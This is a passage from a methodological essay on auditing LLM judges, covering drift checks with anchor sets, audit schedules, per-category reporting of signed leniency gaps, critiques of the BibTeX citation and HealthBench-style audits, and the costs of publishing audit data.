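That experiment involved a worse system, not a changed judge, but Li's anchor test has the same weakness because it also combines topics. Suppose the invented team has 50 anchors in each category and the judge becomes 16 points more lenient on medical advice alone. The pooled anchor gap moves by only 4 points. Separate tests for the four categories would detect this two to three times faster, even with the higher threshold they require, but would take several times longer to detect a small, equal change in every category. The team can run both kinds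 of test with only a slightly higher threshold.

Anchors also cannot reveal faults on new kinds of output. If the assistant starts giving advice about a newly approved drug, the judge may pass dangerous answers while grading every anchor as before. Only newly graded outputs can reveal this. The auditor can then add some of them to the anchor set, but should set a new baseline and keep the results on the original anchors separate.

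Frozen labels can become outdated too. If medical guidance changes, for example, a judge that follows the new guidance may appear to drift. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The team should also keep the anchors out of the judge's prompt and tuning data. Netflix adds its weekly samples to its tuning data, so those samples could not later serve as independent anchors.

### When to repeat the audit

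Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, and found none that tested whether a judge remained stable over time. In their MedJUDGE framework, they propose an alert when results on fixed cases move more than 5% from the baseline, and full revalidation before any version update. They also suggest periodic recalibration, such as every quarter, and a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts.

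These proposed thresholds are untested and could raise false alarms or miss real problems. Five percent of 40 fixed cases is only two verdicts, which may change by chance between runs. The invented judge disagrees with people on 20% of medical answers, so careful clinicians who reviewed every verdict would exceed the override limit from the start. A judge with ten false passes and no false fails per 100 answers would stay below the limit, even though all its errors were in the same direction.

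For the invented team, a reasonable schedule would combine regular checks with checks after particular events:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Have the current judge regrade anchors from every category |
| Every quarter | Have people grade a fresh random sample from each category and regrade some old answers |
| Before a change to the judge's model, prompt, rubric or settings | Compare the old and new judges on the anchors, then on fresh answers |
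| After a new assistant version, a new language or task, or a marked shift in traffic | Have people grade fresh answers in the affected categories |
| After a change of assessors or guidelines | Have the current assessors regrade old answers |
| After a serious complaint about an answer the judge passed | Read similar answers and add new adversarial cases |

The weekly check needs no new human labels, so the team can run it often, provided it uses a test designed for repeated looks. The quarterly sample can catch gradual changes that no particular event would reveal, but it can miss small ones. With 100 medical answers per quarter, the gap must move by about 16 points between two quarters for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Combining several quarters would reveal smaller changes, but the team would learn of them later.

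## Reporting the audit

An overall agreement rate doesn't show how well a judge does in each category. In the invented audit, the judge's verdict matched the reference label on 343 of 400 answers, so the team could accurately report that "the judge agrees with humans 86% of the time." A judge that got every factual, code and creative answer right but 57 of the 100 medical answers wrong would have the same rate.

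### A model report

The same audit fits into a table and a paragraph:

| Category (invented data) | Share of traffic | Both pass / judge only / human only / both fail | Signed gap, points (95% interval) | Judge matches reference label | Two assessors agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 50% | 70 / 4 / 3 / 23 | +1 (−5 to +7) | 93% | 95% |
| Code | 30% | 62 / 5 / 5 / 28 | 0 (−7 to +7) | 90% | 93% |
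| Medical advice | 5% | 58 / 18 / 2 / 22 | +16 (+7 to +24) | 80% | 88% |
| Creative writing | 15% | 60 / 3 / 17 / 20 | −14 (−22 to −5) | 80% | 83% |
| All, weighted by traffic | 100% | | −0.8 (−4 to +3) | 89.5% | 92% |

The team audited judge J (version 2.1, temperature 0, prompt in the appendix) on English answers that the assistant gave in March 2026 and the judge graded on 2 April. The team fixed the four categories on 20 March, before anyone compared verdicts, and drew 100 answers at random from each. Three clinicians graded every medical answer. Two programmers graded every code answer, and two general readers graded every factual and creative one. A third person decided when the two disagreed. All the graders used the judge's rubric and saw the full conversation but not the judge's verdict. The judge passed 18 of the 40 medical answers that clinicians failed, and failed 17 of the 77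 creative answers that readers passed. In a separate adversarial set, it passed 39 of 60 medical answers, all 60 of which clinicians failed. The assistant's overall pass rate is 70.4% on the judge's verdicts and 71.2% on human ones, but medical advice drops from its best category to its worst when humans grade it. Nobody audited answers in other languages. The labels are public, and researchers can apply to read the answers.

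The 86% figure is unweighted, and applying the traffic weights raises it to 89.5%. Neither figure means much without a comparison, because a judge that passed all 400 answers unread would match the reference label on 69% of them. "Humans" is also vague when clinicians graded one category and general readers another.

The judge passes almost half of the bad medical answers, which nobody could work out from the 86%. A team that wants to use the judge to screen medical advice needs this pass rate more than any other figure in the audit.

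### What to include, and why

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, version, settings and full prompt, with the grading dates | Repeat the grading, and tell whether the audit still applies after an update |
| Category definitions and the date the team fixed them | Check that the team chose the categories before it knew where the gaps were |
| How the team drew the outputs, with weights | Tell which outputs the figures describe, and recalculate the totals for another mix |
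| Who the assessors were and what they saw | Decide whether their standard suits the purpose, and whether the judge's verdict could have swayed them |
| The four counts in each category, plus missing verdicts | Recalculate the rates and check the auditor's conclusions |
| The signed gap in each category, with an interval | See whether the judge is lenient or strict, and whether chance could explain it |
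| Agreement between assessors in each category | Distinguish a weak judge from a difficult category |
| Adversarial results, kept apart | Learn which faults the judge misses without mistaking the rate for an everyday one |
| Categories that nobody audited | Avoid applying the results to them |
| Scores and rankings before and after correction | Decide whether the gaps matter |
| The items and labels, or the reason for withholding them | Check individual labels and test other judges |

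Naming the model isn't enough to identify a judge. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers often write only "ChatGPT", without a version, or leave out settings and parts of the prompt. Their framework has 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, including some about the models and prompts the team tried and rejected. But none is directly about whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than people, so a team could answer them all and still leave out the signed gap.

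Missing verdicts can change which judge looks better. In the audit of research-misconduct responses described earlier, Meguimtsop and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of 997 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5% of the 973 responses for which it returned a valid verdict. If the other 24 count as failures, its agreement drops to about 89%, below GPT-5.5's. Readers can make this comparison because the paper gives both denominators.

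An audit should also check the verdicts that produce the published score. Suppose an answer passes only if it meets five criteria, and a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, independently. The judge will pass only 77% of the answers that meet all five. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), LLM judges make several decisions that combine into one final label, so the researchers had raters check the final labels. The six raters were four people and two LLMs, and the paper reports the judges' agreement with each group separately as well as with all six. The pooled figure alone would not show how well the judges agree with people.

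Teams often don't report which categories they did not audit. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, the researchers checked the judge against people or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in every language they used. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such a check is probably least needed. The survey recommends recording the assessors' language skills and subject expertise.

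*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who use LLM labels in a regression publish both the uncorrected and corrected estimates, with standard errors, to show how much the judge's errors affect the results. Its checklist also covers the size of the human-labelled sample and how the researchers selected it. Publishing both estimates would suit pass rates and rankings too.

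### The BibTeX citation audit

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* is a good example of detailed reporting, and its details also reveal some weak arguments. Three models with web search wrote bibliographic entries, and 83.6% of the fields were correct. Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the fields. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, sorted the remaining 1,472 into partly correct, substituted (taken from another paper) and fabricated. One person then relabelled 521 fields from this and two related experiments:

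| Field | Number checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 56 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Issue number | 27 | 92.6% | 0.82 |
| Author | 37 | 89.2% | 0.80 |
| Pages | 65 | 81.5% | 0.67 |
| Title | 157 | 96.8% | 0.54 |
| Volume | 29 | 79.3% | 0.46 |
| Venue | 35 | 80.0% | 0.43 |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 76 | 61.8% | 0.22 |
| Entry type | 39 | 5.1% | 0.00 |
| All fields | 521 | 80.4% | 0.67 |

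The breakdown by field is much more informative than the overall kappa of 0.67. The judge is reliable for years but nearly useless for entry types, such as "article" or "miscellaneous", mainly because the judge and the assessors treat partial matches differently, as described in the first section. Excluding entry types and DOIs raises kappa to 0.84. The paper gives the figures with and without these fields so readers can see the effect of excluding them.

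The paper also includes the full nine-cell table comparing the judge's labels with the person's. The judge was harsher, labeling 158 fields fabricated and 265 partly correct, while the person labeled 112 fabricated and 312 partly correct. Their totals for substituted fields were almost equal, at 98 and 97.

These counts contradict one of the paper's explanations. According to the paper, in 29 disagreements about DOIs, the judge labelled a preprint's DOI as substituted and the person labelled it partly correct. But only 16 fields of any kind received that combination of labels, so at least 13 of the 29 disagreements must have another explanation, unless the table contains an error.

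The test of how the judge affects the headline result is weaker than it appears. The paper concludes that the disagreements hardly matter because replacing the judge's labels with the person's barely changed overall accuracy, as noted in the first section. But accuracy counts only fully correct fields, and the judge and the person were both choosing among three labels for fields that were not fully correct, so swapping one of these labels for another can't change accuracy.

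The paper reports that 1.8% of fields were fabricated. If the human assessor's labels in the audit are typical, the share would be about 1.3%, which suggests that the judge overstated fabrication by more than a third. This estimate is rough, because the audited fields came from three experiments and the calculation ignores sampling weights. The paper's ranking of the three models has better support, since it stays the same when the comparison uses only the fields that the rules settled.

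The audit does not break down the judge's errors by the model that wrote the entry. This matters because Google made both the judge and one of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash. The paper cites its kappas of 0.67 to 0.84 as evidence that the judge didn't favour Gemini, but those figures combine all three models, so they can't rule out such a bias. Comparing judge and human labels separately for each model would address this.

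With only one assessor, there is also no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first about entry types. The paper gives no intervals for the kappas, and some of the groups are small. For example, the judge and the person agreed on 28 of 35 venues, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 64% to 90%.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models respond in health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 48,562 unique rubric criteria, and a model decides whether each response meets them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries positive points for something desirable or negative points for an error, and

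score = points for the criteria met / maximum possible positive points

When a rubric includes negative criteria, an auditor has to define leniency carefully, because a grader that marks criteria as met too readily gives undeserved credit on positive criteria and undeserved penalties on negative ones. If it wrongly marks one criterion worth +5 and one worth −5 as met, the errors cancel and the score doesn't change. The audit should therefore report signed gaps for positive and negative criteria separately, as well as the effect on the score.

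The choice of agreement measure matters too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical answers, follows HealthBench in using macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "met" and "not met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × outputs that both give the label / (2 × outputs that both give it + all disagreements)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It gives the rarer label as much influence as the common one, which is an advantage over raw agreement. But like kappa, it can't show whether a grader is lenient or strict. The invented judge's macro-F1 is 0.77 for medical advice and 0.76 for creative writing. Even if a benchmark published macro-F1 for every health theme, readers would still need the signed gaps.

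*ClinConsensus* also shows why a single human baseline may be inadequate. Two groups totaling 135 physicians graded responses from 23 model runs on 250 cases. For the three models on which the groups agreed best, macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in only 5.3% to 6.5% of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it fell below 0.6 in more than 28%. If an LLM judge agreed poorly with physicians about Claude's answers, the reason might be that those answers are hard to grade.

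Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Before discussing their differences, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. The researchers describe this as substantial agreement, but it is moderate on a common verbal scale, so auditors should always give the number. The project team released the physicians' verdicts, their revisions and the code, and disclosed that the set of verdicts omits two cases because versions of the conversation did not match.

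Their results also show why a stable ranking is not enough. They graded 18 models with the adapted criteria and with a plain machine translation, and the two rankings were similar (Kendall's tau 0.82). Yet the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed. When they graded again with unchanged criteria, 7.3% of verdicts changed, so random variation explains only part of the difference. An audit report should include a repeat-grading figure like this, because without it readers may mistake the judge's inconsistency for an effect of the category.

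A report should also state what result would count as acceptable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) states its rule clearly. Three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics graded 159 responses, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing the automated grader's verdicts or each other's. The grader is acceptable if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes the physicians' average.

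Under the second condition, a team could help its grader pass by checking fewer responses, which widens the interval. If the physicians average 0.85 and the grader scores 0.75, an interval of ±0.05 excludes the physicians' average, but ±0.12 includes it. A safer rule would require the whole interval to lie above a fixed minimum. All 159 responses came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so this check can't show whether the grader grades other models' responses the same way.

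OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers medical consultation, documentation and research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics for each example. This makes the criteria more credible, but it doesn't show that a grader applies them as a physician would. OpenAI also chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its current models, so a grader's error rates on them may not apply to everyday conversations.

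OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 does better on this benchmark than doctors with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. If a model applies the rubrics, as in the original HealthBench, readers need the signed gap between its scores and physicians' scores, reported separately for doctors' answers and GPT-5.4's. Suppose physicians would score both at 70%, but the grader scores doctors' answers 3 points too low and GPT-5.4's 5 points too high. GPT-5.4 would then appear to lead by 8 points. An agreement figure that pooled both sets of answers would not reveal this.

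### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026. NIST invited comments until 31 March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three main parts covers analyzing and reporting results.

An international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union has since built on that draft. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, and it makes several requests that bear on LLM judges. Evaluators should:

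- compare the judge with human judgments on a representative sample, and check it for bias
- keep complete logs, including the judge's, with the model version, provider, prompts and settings
- document each change they make to the rubric or prompts, and its effect
- report results with a measure of uncertainty

These are useful minimum requirements, but they do not include the judge's results by category. A representative sample can make those results harder to obtain, because sampling in proportion to traffic would give the invented team too few medical answers. The team could follow the guide and still publish a single agreement figure. Adding "for each category in which you report scores" to the request for human comparison would mostly fix this.

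A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST applied mixed-effects modeling to results from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. That work is about the tested LLMs' scores, but the partial pooling described earlier uses the same family of methods.

The items above also apply to system cards, the documents AI developers publish about a new model's tests. When an LLM judge produces a score in a system card, readers need the same information about the judge as they would in a research paper.

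### The costs of full reporting

Publishing every output and label would make an audit easiest to check, but it could harm users. Someone who asks about a rare illness and mentions a small town may be identifiable even without a name. The team could instead publish one row per answer with its category, weight, judge verdict and human verdicts, but no text. Readers could then recalculate every gap and interval, but they couldn't check whether a clinician was right about a particular answer. To allow that, the team could let researchers read the text under a confidentiality agreement. The team should also replace assessors' names with codes.

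Very small categories need extra care because even the counts may identify someone. If only two answers concern a certain genetic disorder, the team can leave that category's row out of the report and say so. Merging it with another category would also protect the users, but it could hide a gap between the judge and the human assessors.

Published items can also end up in a model's training data, which would make a later test on them too easy. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. The team could still release a random sample as evidence of quality. If it released 30 of the 100 medical answers and outside clinicians found no wrong labels, the error rate among all 100 would probably be below 10%. The team would then exclude those 30 answers from future audits.

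An auditor could also test judges blind, by running them on private items and returning only the counts for each category. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar NIST programme, AITE, which tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text. The auditor should limit the number of attempts, since a developer who can submit hundreds of prompts will eventually find one that does well on the private items by luck.

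Developers may also tune their systems to the audit. If the team announces that its judge overlooks dosage errors in confident prose, a developer who wants a high score has less reason to fix those errors. The team can publish the 16-point gap immediately, give the details to the people who maintain the judge, and publish those details once the judge is fixed. Outsiders can't examine the explanation until then, so it helps if an independent auditor has seen the evidence.

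When the list of categories is known, people may focus on it and neglect everything else. To counter this, the auditor can add one or two unannounced categories to each audit and give dated definitions of them to a third party before grading. After the audit, readers can confirm that the auditor didn't choose those categories to suit the results.

None of these concerns justifies leaving out the signed gaps, the human baseline or a list of what the audit did not cover. Except in very small categories, a team can publish all three without revealing any user's words or any test item.
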